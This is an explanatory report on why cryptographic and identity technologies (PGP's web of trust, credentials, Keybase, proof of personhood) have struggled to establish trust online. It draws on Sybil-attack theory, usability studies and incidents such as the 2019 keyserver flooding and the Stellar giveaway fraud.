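# Why single-technology fixes for trust online have usually fallen short

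## What would it mean for a technology to fix trust?

Online trust is people's willingness to rely on others they know only through a network. *Securing Trust Online*, by the philosopher Nissenbaum (2001), lists what makes it harder to establish than trust between neighbours. People online can hide who they are. They cannot see each other's age, manner or clothes, and they often do not know what rules apply or who will step in if a deal goes wrong.

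Since the early 1990s, engineers have tried to fix trust online with a series of technologies, most of which rely on cryptography. PGP, an encryption program from 1991, let users vouch for one another. Keybase, a service that opened in 2014, tied cryptographic keys to social media accounts. Blockchain projects offered people identities that no company or state could take away, and governments and firms have enrolled people by fingerprint, face and iris. The newest proposal is proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a human who holds no other account in the same system. How well any of these could have worked depends a good deal on what "trust" means and what their cryptography can prove.

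### Keys, signatures and credentials

Suppose Anna, in Lisbon, wants to rent a flat in Tallinn from a man who calls himself Mart Tamm. They have never met, and he wants a €1,000 deposit before she arrives.

Estonians can sign contracts online with their national identity card, an example *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) mentions in passing. The card's chip holds a private key, which is a very large secret number. It forms a key pair with a public key, which anyone may see. Suppose Tamm signs a lease this way and sends it to Anna. His card combines the text with the private key to produce a string of digits, the signature. Anna's computer then runs a calculation on the lease, the signature and the public key. If the numbers fit, whoever signed had the private key, and nobody has changed the lease since. Key pairs can also keep messages secret, because anyone can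 encrypt a message with the public key but only the private key will decrypt it.

Anna now knows that the lease was signed with a particular key. To connect the key to a person, she needs a credential, a signed digital statement about a person that others can check without asking the signer each time. Here the Estonian state has signed a statement that the public key belongs to Mart Tamm. The state is the issuer, Tamm is the holder, and Anna, or the rental site acting for her, is the verifier. Her computer checks the state's signature just as it checked Tamm's, using the state's public key, which she has to get from a source she already trusts. She still has to trust someone, but it is now a government instead of a stranger, which is probably an improvement in this case.

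A credential can also reveal much less than a name. Adler and colleagues describe anonymous credentials that could let holders prove they are over 18 without revealing anything else.

### Four claims that sound alike

Anna might want to know any of four things about the man with the flat, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

- This is the same account as before. If the key on the lease also signed messages to a previous tenant last spring, the same person wrote both, unless someone has stolen the key. Nobody needs a name for this.
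- This is the named person. The state's credential supports this one.
- This is a human with only one account. The flat has twelve glowing reviews. Perhaps twelve tenants wrote them, or perhaps Tamm's cousin did, with twelve email addresses.
- This person deserves trust. The flat exists, Tamm will hand over the keys, and he will return the deposit.

Even if Mart Tamm is fully identified and has only one account, he can still keep the €1,000. Anna can use his name to find him afterwards, but how useful that is depends on whether a court will help her.

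Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust, as distinct from being trusted or being identified. Technical writing often blurs these distinctions. Nissenbaum complained that security engineers call a device "trusted" when they mean that they believe it is trustworthy. Adler and colleagues write that personhood credentials give people "a way to signal their trustworthiness", although by their own definition such a credential certifies only that the issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not received one from it before. They define a trustworthy interaction as one that meets the reasonable expectations of the people in it. Members of a forum may reasonably expect to be talking to people, and a credential can help meet that expectation, but a real person can still be a con artist.

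### The Sybil attack

The twelve reviews are a small Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many by creating many accounts. The term comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, where computers share work without a central server. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single bad machine can destroy the file. If one machine can pose as several, it may end up holding every copy.

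In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) proved how hard it is, without a central authority, to prevent one participant from posing as several. His model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives and that nobody can jam the network or break the cryptography. Each participant shows the others an identity, for instance a short fingerprint computed from a public key. This identity is persistent, and no one can forge it. But a participant can make a second key pair as easily as the first, and nobody looking at two fingerprints can tell whether they have one owner or two. Douceur noted that most earlier research on electronic identity had dealt with persistence and forgery but not distinctness.

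Without an authority to vouch for identities, participants can test newcomers themselves. They set a task that one computer could not do for two identities at once, such as answering within a very short time, storing a large block of random data or solving a puzzle that takes heavy computation. But the weakest honest participant must be able to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass for ρ participants (rounded down). If an old phone can pass the test, someone with the power of 5,000 old phones can have 5,000 identities. All identities must also be tested at the same time, or an attacker can pass under one name and then use the same machine to pass under another. Storage tests partly avoid this problem because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the data, but participants must then keep their disks filled with test data.

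The alternative is to accept a newcomer once *q* existing members vouch for it. If a group of attackers controls *q* accepted identities, whether through its numbers or its computing power, it can use them to vouch for any number of invented ones. Even a lone attacker with a weak machine can gain extra identities if the honest members test newcomers at different times, because it can present a new identity to each group of *q* members in turn. With 300 honest members and *q* set to three, it can get 100 identities accepted.

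Douceur concluded that a network can hold off the attack only if its members have nearly equal resources, all of them check all identities at the same moment, and more members must vouch for an identity than there are bad participants in the whole system. He thought none of these conditions was realistic on a large scale. He also cited PGP's web of trust, in which users sign each other's public keys to vouch for them, as the tempting human version of vouching, and warned that false identities present at the start could undermine the chain.

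The proof covers only computers that know each other through messages, though, and people can meet. It also establishes what is possible, not what is profitable. A rental site that charges five euros per account doesn't disprove Douceur's result, but the fee may have made extra accounts unprofitable for the cousin. Douceur also assumes that a central authority can ensure each participant gets exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* counts trusted certification as the most commonly cited answer, but points out that he offered no method for ensuring this. Somebody still has to tell people apart, which no signature scheme does.

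### Technological fixes

Some of the hopes for these systems go well beyond computer security and reflect a way of thinking that the physicist Alvin Weinberg named. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966), then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked whether there were "Quick Technological Fixes" for deep social problems. By social engineering he meant changing how people behave through law, education and persuasion (in computer security, the phrase now means tricking people into giving up their passwords). In this report, a technological fix is an attempt to solve a social problem mainly by introducing a technology, without first changing people's behaviour or institutions.

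Weinberg's favourite new example was the intrauterine device. A woman using the pill had to stay motivated every day, whereas with an IUD she had to decide only once. He also liked desalination, which would supply more water without anyone having to be persuaded to use less, and safer cars, which protect people even if they drive badly. The attraction was partly administrative. Weinberg (1966), in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, a lecture from the same year, observed that the success of a technological project is easy to judge (the H-bomb "either goes off or it doesn't go off") and that such a project needs the consent of only a few people.

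Weinberg was less naive than his reputation suggests. He conceded in his essay that fixes tend to replace one social problem with another and that technology will never remove the need for social engineering, though it can widen the options and provide more time. Historians have been harsher. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, quotes Thomas Hughes's verdict that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix". The term "technological fix" is now close to an insult, and Sætra and Selinger (2024) regret this in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*. They argue that past failures are inductive evidence about the next attempt but cannot prove that it must fail. Critics also tend to forget how hard it is to change people's behaviour quickly by any other means.

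In *Nature* in December 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for predicting which technological fixes have a chance, and Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them. First, the technology should largely embody the link between cause and effect, so that using it solves the problem. Second, people should be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Third, research should be improving an existing standard technical core. Vaccines meet all three, and they work even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call a notoriously dysfunctional American health system. Reading instruction meets none of them very well, and a century of research has produced no method that clearly beats the rest.

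The rules give different results for different claims in Anna's problem. Forged signatures look like the vaccine case. The mathematics blocks forgery directly, the check either passes or fails, and engineers have been improving the same core of public-key cryptography for decades. Whether Tamm deserves trust looks more like the reading case. The harm would come from his intentions, and there is no agreed test for those, let alone a standard device. "One human, one account" falls somewhere between the two, because a duplicate is easy to define in principle, but finding one means comparing living people with each other.

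The rules are only a rough guide, though. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz show in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a body of theory or a standard core to improve. Almudi and colleagues would still use the rules to screen out unpromising routes, so breaking them is a reason to doubt a technology but not to rule it out.

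### Is security the same thing as trust?

If a fix made it impossible for Tamm to cheat Anna, Nissenbaum would deny that Anna then trusted him. She was arguing against the view, common among security experts and promoters of online shopping around 2000, that access controls, identification and surveillance would together produce trust. She thought these measures would fail to do so in two ways.

Nissenbaum argues that guarantees against harm go too far to produce trust, because trust involves vulnerability. She borrows from the philosopher Annette Baier the idea that to trust someone is to accept that they could harm you while not expecting them to. Removing the possibility of harm leaves only safety, such as one feels beside a violent psychopath in shackles. People also come to trust those who had the chance to betray them and did not, and a guarantee removes that chance. Nissenbaum also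 cites evidence that monitoring can weaken people's own motivation to behave well.

Security technologies fall short because they keep out outsiders, while much of the harm comes from people and firms with legitimate access. In one set of American homicide figures, strangers made up only 22 per cent of killers in cases where the relationship was known. Online, respectable companies have tracked visitors and collected their data without permission.

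The overshooting argument rests partly on a definition that Anna might not care about. The jurist Richard Posner, whom Nissenbaum quotes, held that trust is "merely an imperfect substitute for information", so nobody should miss it where full information is available. A more useful reply is that real security measures almost never deliver certainty. They reduce the risk, which makes more people willing to take it. Nissenbaum's own article provides much of the material for this reply. She describes identity as a thread on which people string the history of their dealings, without which reputations cannot form. She calls the limits on what cardholders lose to fraud a kind of "trust insurance" that makes people readier to buy. If the rental site held Anna's deposit until she had seen the flat, she would risk a wasted trip instead of €1,000, and Tamm could still show what he was like. Nissenbaum's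 conclusion also allows that security "developed wisely" may leave enough freedom for trust to grow.

Security can make it easier to trust people, but it can still fall short of fixing trust. A landlord with a valid identity card may intend to keep a tenant's deposit dishonestly. He is an insider, and better identification only confirms that he is allowed in.

### Five questions for any system

Even where the cryptography holds, a system can fail for other reasons, and five questions bring out most of them.

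1. Can ordinary people use it? A tool that makes its users check a key before every message is closer to the pill than to the IUD.
2. What happens when someone loses a key? If the key is the identity, a phone at the bottom of a river takes the identity with it. Designers can add recovery, a procedure by which the owner regains the identity, but a thief may try the same procedure.
3. Who gains by adopting it? Tamm goes to the trouble of getting a credential, and much of the benefit goes to Anna.
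4. Who must move first? A credential that no site accepts is useless to its holder, and a site gains nothing by accepting a credential that nobody holds. Weinberg's big projects could start once a president had decided. Here thousands of sites and millions of people have to decide, and each has a reason to wait for the others.
5. Does the proven fact bear on the harm? Anna is afraid of losing €1,000. Proof that Tamm is a human being with a single account does very little about that. Proof that he owns the flat would do rather more.

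## Why did PGP's web of trust stay small?

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer and peace activist, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in June 1991. It was a free program for encrypting files and email, and he wanted ordinary people to have it before governments could restrict such tools. But Anna would still need a way to tell whether a public key labelled "Mart Tamm" was really his. An impostor who had made the key could read whatever she encrypted with it.

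Zimmermann had PGP's users vouch for each other's keys, while a rival email standard of the time relied on a hierarchy of certificate authorities. In the 1992 manual for PGP 2.0, he predicted that people would choose their own "trusted introducers", collect signatures on their keys and pass them along. He expected this to produce a "decentralized fault-tolerant web of confidence for all public keys".

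By the end of 2009, the part of PGP's web of trust where everyone could verify everyone else contained about 45,000 keys. Vouching for keys worked well enough among acquaintances but was of little use to strangers. It also took more work than most users would do for a benefit that went largely to somebody else.

### How key signing works

Suppose Anna meets Bea at a conference. Bea shows her passport and reads out the fingerprint of her public key, and Anna checks both. At home, Anna signs a statement that the key belongs to Bea and uploads it to a keyserver, a public directory of keys. Anyone who relies on Anna's judgement can now use Bea's key without meeting her. At key-signing parties, dozens of people do this in one session. GnuPG's *Building your web of trust*, a handbook page for the best-known free program of the PGP type, advises conference-goers to look for such a party and to offer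 to hold one if there is none. It also tells new users that the obstacles to building a web "are not technical problems; they are social problems".

Anna's signature on Bea's key is evidence that the key belongs to Bea, but it doesn't show whether Bea checks passports carefully before signing other people's keys. PGP and GnuPG therefore keep a separate rating, called introducer trust, for how far the user relies on each person to check identities. Anna has to enter these ratings by hand, and they stay on her own computer.

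*Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, by Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, describes GnuPG's default rules for accepting a key that the user has not signed. One chain of signatures from the user's own key is enough if the user fully trusts every introducer along it. If the user trusts them only partly, GnuPG requires three separate chains. No chain may be longer than five keys.

The longest chain to Tamm runs through four introducers, with his own key as the fifth. If each introducer checks identities correctly 95 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so nearly one such chain in five contains a bad check. Most bad checks do no harm, because most people who ask for a signature give their real name. They matter when somebody is trying to get a false key accepted.

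Requiring three signatures, by contrast, makes errors less likely. If three partly trusted friends have each checked Tamm's key, and each gets such checks wrong one time in five, all three will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. This again assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, which may not be true at a key-signing party, where one odd document can fool everybody. At the 2006 conference of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system, the developer Martin Krafft took an identity card from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a real country, to the key-signing party, and many of the programmers accepted it.

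### How far the signatures reached

Ulrich and colleagues downloaded the contents of the keyservers in December 2009 and mapped which keys had signed which. The servers held about 2.7 million keys, but most were not part of the web of trust. After the researchers excluded expired, revoked and defective keys, along with keys that had neither signed another nor been signed, 325,410 keys remained, with 816,785 signatures between them.

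Even these keys did not form one network, because signatures run in one direction. If Bea signs Anna's key, people who trust Bea can find a chain to Anna, but Anna cannot verify anyone until she signs a key herself. Two people can verify each other only if a chain runs each way. Ulrich and colleagues sorted the keys into groups in which this held for every pair, and the largest group had 44,952 keys. The other keys fell into about 240,000 groups, more than 100,000 of which had only one key.

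Almost everything a user could get from the web depended on being in the largest group. Its members could find chains of signatures to one another and to about 92,000 keys outside it, while someone in a small group could verify hardly anybody. Joining was easy in principle, since it only required exchanging signatures with one member, but most people never did. The German publisher Heise, which ran a signing service, had signed 23,813 keys, but only 2,578 of those were in the largest group. The owners of the rest had a reputable signature on their keys but had apparently not signed any key that led back to the group.

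The 2.7 million figure makes the web look worse than it was, because nobody could delete a key from these servers and many of the keys must have belonged to people who had forgotten about them. The 45,000 figure makes the web look better than it was. The shortest chain between two members of the largest group averaged 6.07 steps, which is over GnuPG's limit of five. Within five steps, the best-placed key could reach 40,100 others, and three-quarters of the keys could reach 30,500 or fewer. About a third had signed fewer than three other keys, so their owners could not have found three separate chains to anyone else and had to trust a single chain fully.

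Those counts are also upper limits. Trust ratings are private, so Ulrich and colleagues could see only signatures and had to count a chain as usable whether or not anyone trusted the people along it.

### Why chains through strangers were worth little

Hal Finney, one of PGP's early programmers, thought that most people had misunderstood the web. In *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions*, he asked readers to imagine a chain in which Anna has signed Bea's key, Bea has signed Carl's, Carl has signed Dora's, and Dora has signed Tamm's. Every signature is sound, but Anna has never heard of Dora. The signatures on Dora's key establish her name, but Anna also needs to know whether Dora checks passports or signs whatever people put in front of her. Finney concluded that Anna can rely only on the keys of people she knows, personally or by reputation, and on the keys those people have signed.

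A web of trust that stops at two links connects only friends of friends. Many people had hoped it would connect nearly everybody, which would take about six links if any two people are about six acquaintances apart. GnuPG's own wiki comes to much the same conclusion, and adds that most people do not want to rate introducers. For them the program accepts only the keys they have signed themselves, which makes the web "effectively useless", according to the wiki.

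Ulrich and colleagues found that three-quarters of the keys in the largest group could reach about 3,300 others or fewer within three steps, and far fewer within two. That is still useful to someone whose correspondents all go to the same conferences, but those keys would rarely include one belonging to someone outside that circle, such as a landlord in Tallinn.

As a remedy, Finney suggested a second kind of signature with which Bea could vouch for Carl's care in signing as well as for his name. The OpenPGP standard, which PGP and GnuPG follow, later included something similar, but it never became common. These signatures would have been much scarcer than ordinary ones, because people can check a stranger's passport in a minute but have to know him well to vouch for his judgement.

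The hand-entered ratings did protect users from false identities, which Douceur had warned could undermine a web of this kind. An attacker can create a thousand keys that all sign one another, but Ulrich and colleagues thought this attack unlikely to work on PGP's users, because none of those signatures counts until Anna marks one of the invented people as a trusted introducer. A program that filled in the ratings automatically would have extended the web a good deal, but it would also have let in the attacker's keys.

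### Would better software have helped?

Many security researchers blamed PGP's troubles on its software design, and they had good evidence. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested PGP 5.0, which had an attractive graphical interface and was advertised as suitable for novices. They recruited twelve experienced email users, none of whom could explain the difference between public and private keys. Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send the candidate's itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. Whitten and Tygar supplied manuals and played the colleagues, answering the participants' emails.

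Four of the twelve managed it. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of these seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it for him. One participant forgot her pass phrase during the session. The most common mistake, made by seven people, was to encrypt the message with their own public key, so their colleagues could not read it. One man made a new key pair for each of his colleagues and used those.

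All this happened before anyone reached the web of trust. Whitten and Tygar's standard for what a user must be able to do did not include signing keys or judging a key by its signatures. They still made such judgments possible by signing every colleague's key with the campaign manager's key. Of the eight participants who fetched the keys, three wondered aloud whether they could trust them. One of the three noticed the manager's signatures and was reassured, but none of them used PGP's ratings. Whitten and Tygar recommended hiding the ratings from beginners, who mostly wanted protection from eavesdroppers and would be inclined to trust any key they found.

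Sixteen years later, *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) repeated the exercise with Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to ordinary webmail. Twenty students came in pairs of friends, and the two friends in each pair sat in separate rooms. One had to send the other encrypted tax details and get an encrypted confirmation code back. Each pair had between 30 and 45 minutes.

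One of the ten pairs succeeded. It took the full 45 minutes and was the only pair with a member who had already learned about public-key cryptography. In seven pairs, including the successful one, someone encrypted a message with the sender's own key, a mistake also seen in 1999. One participant got the information across by sending his friend his private key and its password, which defeats the purpose of encryption. Another said that in real life, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

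These samples are small, and the 2015 one consisted entirely of students, so the exact success rates don't mean much. The repeated mistake is better evidence. Most users of two quite different interfaces had the same wrong idea of which key does what, which makes it harder to blame the interface design.

In 2005, Simson Garfinkel and Robert Miller argued that Whitten and Tygar's participants had failed more because of PGP's certification model than because of its interface. Under that model, people must obtain keys, judge who vouches for them and manage the results before they can send a safe message. Garfinkel and Miller tested an alternative called key continuity, in which the email program automatically creates a key and attaches the public half to outgoing mail. The program also stores the key that came with each correspondent's first message, and warns the user if a later message comes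 with a different key or none. In their experiment, this made novices considerably harder to fool.

With key continuity, Anna would learn that today's message came from the same sender as last week's, but not that he is Mart Tamm. Garfinkel and Miller found that their participants still fell for attackers who wrote from a new address. Continuity therefore works well for people who already correspond, but it does little for a first message from a stranger, which is where the web of trust was supposed to help and mostly didn't.

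### The attack on the keyservers

The web also depended on public keyservers, where Bea could publish her signature on Anna's key. The main group of keyservers, the SKS network, let anybody add signatures to anybody's key. Their software deliberately had no way to delete anything, so that a government could not force an operator to remove a key. Ulrich and colleagues thought this made the web robust, because an attacker could not break chains by removing keys.

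In June 2019 somebody attached so many junk signatures to two OpenPGP keys that they became useless. The keys belonged to Robert Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, both prominent in the OpenPGP community, and one acquired nearly 150,000 junk signatures, according to Decipher's *OpenPGP certificate attack worries experts*. Neal (2019) explained on the website of Sequoia, a newer OpenPGP program, that anyone who fetched the keys now had to download tens of megabytes instead of tens of kilobytes. Nobody could prevent such attacks without redesigning the servers. A worse problem was that importing a flooded key would very likely break a vulnerable OpenPGP program in ways that were hard to diagnose, as Hansen warned in *SKS Keyserver network attack*. Sophos' *OpenPGP experts targeted by long feared poisoning attack* (2019) quotes Gillmor as saying that his own cryptographic identity was "unusable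 in standard workflows".

The attack needed no cryptographic skill. The attacker used the servers as Bea would have, but 150,000 times, and the servers had no way to distinguish a friend's signature from junk.

Within weeks, GnuPG's developers changed its default settings so that it ignores other people's signatures when it fetches a key from a keyserver. A new server that had opened the same month, keys.openpgp.org, did not pass on such signatures at all. These measures worked, but they excluded the signatures that made up the public web of trust. The maintainers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, still wanted a web of trust and had to build their own in 2019, according to the Linux news site LWN.

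### Signatures that hardly anyone could check

If difficult software had been the main obstacle, programmers should have done much better than students. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the main public store of software written in Python. For years it let authors upload a PGP signature with each file for downloaders to check.

PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in May 2023, and *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) gives the figures behind the decision. In the previous three years, authors had uploaded about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 different keys. Around 30 per cent of the keys were not on any major keyserver, which made them hard for downloaders to find. Nearly half of the others had expired or had never carried proper identity information. Only 36 per cent of the keys were useful for checking a signature. Even if all 50,000 signatures had been made with those keys, they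 would have covered only 0.3 per cent of the files uploaded in that period.

Some of the keys may have been missing because the old keyserver network was failing by 2019. But Stufft's test was also generous. A key passed if it was current, had made a valid signature and had a name properly attached. The test didn't check whether a downloader had any reason to believe the name, which is what the web of trust was meant to establish.

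The incentives were poor for both authors and users. An author had to create a key, keep it safe and renew it, but the benefit went to people who downloaded the file. Those people had to assemble their own collection of keys to trust, which the slides for the 2023 PyCon talk *Ergonomic codesigning for the Python ecosystem* describe as hard to do correctly. Python's standard installer never checked the signatures, so an author who stopped signing would probably have heard no complaints. According to the slides, fewer than 10 per cent of packages had signatures.

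Python's core developers have since dropped PGP for their own releases too, starting with Python 3.14 in October 2025. Release managers now sign with a service called Sigstore by logging in to an existing online account. In a piece carried by PyCoder's Weekly, the developer who proposed the change argued that it moves responsibility for long-lived keys from volunteers to professional teams at the identity platforms and a certificate authority. He considered this a good trade because developers already trust those platforms with their accounts, and the arrangement has been fairly convenient for Python. Finney had anticipated something like this when he wrote that, without a better way of judging introducers, people might have to choose between an unsigned key and one signed by "some faceless bureaucracy".

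### Why Debian's keyring works

The web of trust does work inside Debian. The project has around a thousand developers in dozens of countries, many of whom rarely meet, and each can upload software that will run on many computers. Newcomers who want that right need signatures on their keys from existing developers and must pass a review of their skills and past work. A small team of volunteers then adds their keys to the keyring, the project's official collection of members' keys. Debian's servers refuse uploads that aren't signed with a key in the keyring. Key-signing parties have become rarer elsewhere, but Debian still held them at its 2024 conference, according to LWN.

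Debian differs from the public web in several ways. Its members are programmers, who can cope with the software, and they don't have to rate introducers because a server checks each signature against a single list. A developer who loses a key has colleagues who can sign a new one. Most importantly, a key is useful from the first day because developers need one to upload packages or vote in the project's elections. Debian can enforce this requirement on every developer, so the key's usefulness doesn't depend on adoption outside the project.

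These advantages come from Debian as an organisation, not from PGP. Developers use the web of trust to decide whether a newcomer's key is genuine. After that they depend on a central list and the people who maintain it, which is close to the authority that Douceur thought a network would need. The public doesn't take part. When someone installs a Debian package, the computer checks it against a few project keys that came with the system.

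A valid PGP key doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, a compression tool that Debian and many other projects include, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in two releases and signed both with a PGP key. The signatures were valid, and they correctly showed that the releases came from the usual maintainer. The tampered code had reached Debian's development versions before Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that his logins had become slightly slow and traced the cause to the backdoor.

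### OpenPGP in the mid-2020s

According to LWN, PGP use has waned, although software projects and Linux distributions still rely on it, and many developers would like to be rid of it. The people who maintain OpenPGP have split over its future. Werner Koch, GnuPG's principal author, rejected a revision that an Internet Engineering Task Force working group was preparing, and in 2023 he and his allies launched a rival specification, LibrePGP. The task force published its version in July 2024 as RFC 9580.

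Programs on both sides can still handle keys in the older format, but the new formats are incompatible, so a program that follows only one specification cannot use a new-style key from the other. GnuPG follows LibrePGP, while Sequoia and the libraries of Proton, a Swiss email company, follow the official standard. The two camps had not reunited by the end of 2025, and a user who wants to be able to write to everybody has good reason to stay with the old format. Debian has begun to move away from GnuPG for checking packages. Version 13, released in August 2025, uses a Sequoia tool instead on most types of computer.

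Proton is also the best evidence that OpenPGP's encryption can reach people who will never attend a key-signing party. The company reported 100 million accounts across its services in 2023, and its email service encrypts messages between its customers with OpenPGP. The software automatically creates each customer's keys and fetches the recipient's, so customers can hardly make the mistake that seven of the ten pairs in Ruoti and colleagues' study made. Very few of these customers sign one another's keys. Unless they check a fingerprint themselves, they rely on Proton to supply the right keys.

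## What did Keybase improve, and why did it fade?

Max Krohn and Chris Coyne, who had earlier helped start the dating site OkCupid, launched Keybase in February 2014. Like Proton, it started with a central directory of keys, but its users' software could check every entry for itself.

Keybase (2015) thought PGP's users were wrong to check each other's legal identities, because people who meet online know each other by their usernames. It saw little point in reviewing a stranger's driving licence ("who cares what it says!"). If Anna has followed a programmer's work for years on GitHub, a site where people share code, she wants the key of whoever runs that account and doesn't need to know the name in his passport.

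Keybase removed most of the technical obstacles that had kept PGP's web of trust small. It had 407,163 users by August 2019, according to *Keybase*, a page by Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves endangered websites. Nine months later the founders sold the company to Zoom, and development nearly stopped. Too few people seem to have wanted verified identities for their own sake, and Keybase had not started charging those who did.

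### One proof, step by step

Suppose Bea, who is well known on Twitter, joins Keybase, and Anna wants to send her an encrypted message. The *Server* section of Keybase's documentation describes what happens.

1. Bea's software signs a statement that she is "bea" on Keybase and "@bea_writes" on Twitter. She posts it on Twitter, and Keybase keeps a copy.
2. Anna's software asks the Keybase server for Bea's key. The server sends the key, the Twitter username and a link to the tweet.
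3. Anna's software fetches the tweet from Twitter and checks the signature against the key.
4. Anna looks at the usernames that passed and decides whether this is the Bea she means.

The third step shows that one person controls the Keybase account, the Twitter account and the private key. That person could still be an attacker who has broken into both accounts. Bea can make this harder by adding proofs for GitHub and her own website, since an attacker would then have to control all of them at once.

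Once satisfied, Anna can "follow" Bea, which means signing a snapshot of Bea's usernames and keys. Anna's other devices then accept Bea without asking again, and they warn Anna if something changes. The snapshots are public, so other people can use them too. If a hundred people signed the same snapshot last winter, it can't be the result of a break-in this morning. But Anna doesn't need other people's signatures to verify Bea and, unlike in PGP's web of trust, she never has to judge how carefully a stranger checks passports.

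This proves only that the same person is behind two accounts. It doesn't show Bea's legal name, how many other accounts she has or whether she is honest. If Anna knows Mart Tamm only from an advertisement for a flat, she wouldn't recognise any username of his, so Keybase can't help.

### How users could check the server

A central directory is an attractive target. Krohn and Coyne assumed that somebody might take over theirs, so they had each user's software record every change to an account as a signed statement in a public chain. Each statement carries a number and a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in that statement changes. The server cannot add a statement to Bea's chain because it doesn't have her private keys, and it cannot remove one from the middle without breaking the chain.

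A dishonest server could still leave off the end of a user's chain. Suppose Bea's laptop is stolen and she cancels its key. The server could show Anna the chain from before the cancellation, and Anna would encrypt her message to the stolen laptop as well. PGP's keyservers had the same weakness, because they could withhold a cancellation.

To prevent this, Keybase combined the latest hash from every user's chain in a Merkle tree, where each hash is computed from the hashes below it, up to a single root hash at the top. Any change to any chain changes the root, which the server signs and publishes. Anna's software checks that the latest hash in Bea's chain matches the one in the tree.

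An attacker who controlled the server could still build two trees, one for Anna and one for everybody else. But he would have to keep Anna from ever comparing roots with anyone who had seen the other tree, because a mismatch would expose him. Keybase made the comparison easy by writing the root into Bitcoin's blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and later into the blockchain of another currency, Stellar. People who used Keybase only through its website did not get these protections.

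### A key for each device

PGP users normally have one main key pair, which they must copy to every computer they use. If they lose one of those computers, they may have to start again. In September 2015, Keybase (2015) switched to a separate key pair for each device. When Bea buys a phone, it makes its own keys, and her laptop signs the new public key into her chain. No private key leaves the device that made it. If she loses the phone, she cancels its key from the laptop and keeps her proofs and followers. Someone with only one computer could write down a "paper key", a string of words that can authorise the next machine.

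This seems to have worked. In March 2019, Keybase reported that its users had added or removed devices ten times as often as they had reset their accounts, a step required after losing every device. But the ratio doesn't count people who lost all their devices and never came back.

With PGP, both people had to have keys before either could send anything. Keybase also reduced this problem by letting users share an encrypted file with a Twitter username before the person behind it had joined. Krohn hoped such files would bring in new users.

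### Dependence on other companies, and on one server

Keybase could verify people only on sites that let them post a public statement. In March 2017 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase closed its public payment pages, where customers had posted their Keybase proofs. *Abrupt Termination of Coinbase Support* explains that Keybase then removed about 11,000 Coinbase links from profiles. The damage was small, much less than losing Twitter would have caused, because Coinbase was the least popular type of proof and people who had followed someone partly because of a Coinbase name kept that person's keys and other proofs.

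The dependence on Keybase itself was more serious. Anybody could read the apps' code and copy the public tree, but the server's code was closed and all the apps relied on that one server. Users could detect a dishonest server with the chains and the tree, but these could not replace the server if it went away. A user of Arch, another version of Linux, reported in *Outdated. Update urgent or the package is useless* that the outdated version Arch still distributed had stopped working entirely after Keybase changed a security certificate.

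### The Stellar giveaway

In 2018 the Stellar Development Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the Stellar currency, began funding Keybase. On 9 September 2019 the two announced that they would give Keybase's users up to 2 billion lumens (units of the currency) over 20 months. Hackett (2019), writing in *Fortune*, valued the giveaway at roughly $120 million. In the first payment, 280,000 people each received 356 lumens, worth about $20.

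Existing users qualified automatically. This rule worked well, according to Dale (2019), in *Stellar Tried to Give Away 2B XLM Tokens on Keybase*, presumably because nobody had known that there would be a reason to create fake accounts. But Stellar wanted new people. Stellar Development Foundation's *The 2b lumen keybase space drop* set the rule for them: they had to connect a GitHub or Hacker News account that was older than the announcement. (Hacker News is a discussion site popular with programmers.)

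Fraudsters responded by looking for old accounts to steal. Millions of leaked passwords circulate online, and a simple program can try them on one site after another until one opens a forgotten account. GitHub and Hacker News complained of "immense operational strain", and about a week after the announcement Keybase stopped accepting new registrations through either site.

For the November payment, Keybase asked newcomers to confirm a phone number by text message and used its own filters to look for human-like behaviour. About 150,000 new accounts passed. Krohn, who was Keybase's chief executive, told Dale that the company could not really know how many of them were bots. Text messages were a weak test because people could rent throwaway phone numbers. Stellar's own announcement of the giveaway had praised a Keybase bot that rented them out for a tiny sum in lumens.

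In December the partners gave up. In their closing announcement, which CryptoSlate quotes, they complained that they could not filter out the "hordes of fake people". They made a third and last payment, which brought the total to 300 million lumens (about $16 million), or 15 per cent of what they had advertised.

The cryptography worked throughout. Someone who had stolen an old GitHub account did control it, so their proof was valid. But Keybase and Stellar also treated that proof as evidence that each new account belonged to a different person. An old GitHub account had been a fairly good sign of this while nobody gained much by faking it. At $20 a payment, though, someone with a thousand accounts could collect $20,000 a month. Krohn observed that the giveaway's payments were too small for some real people to bother with but potentially very lucrative for a bot farm.

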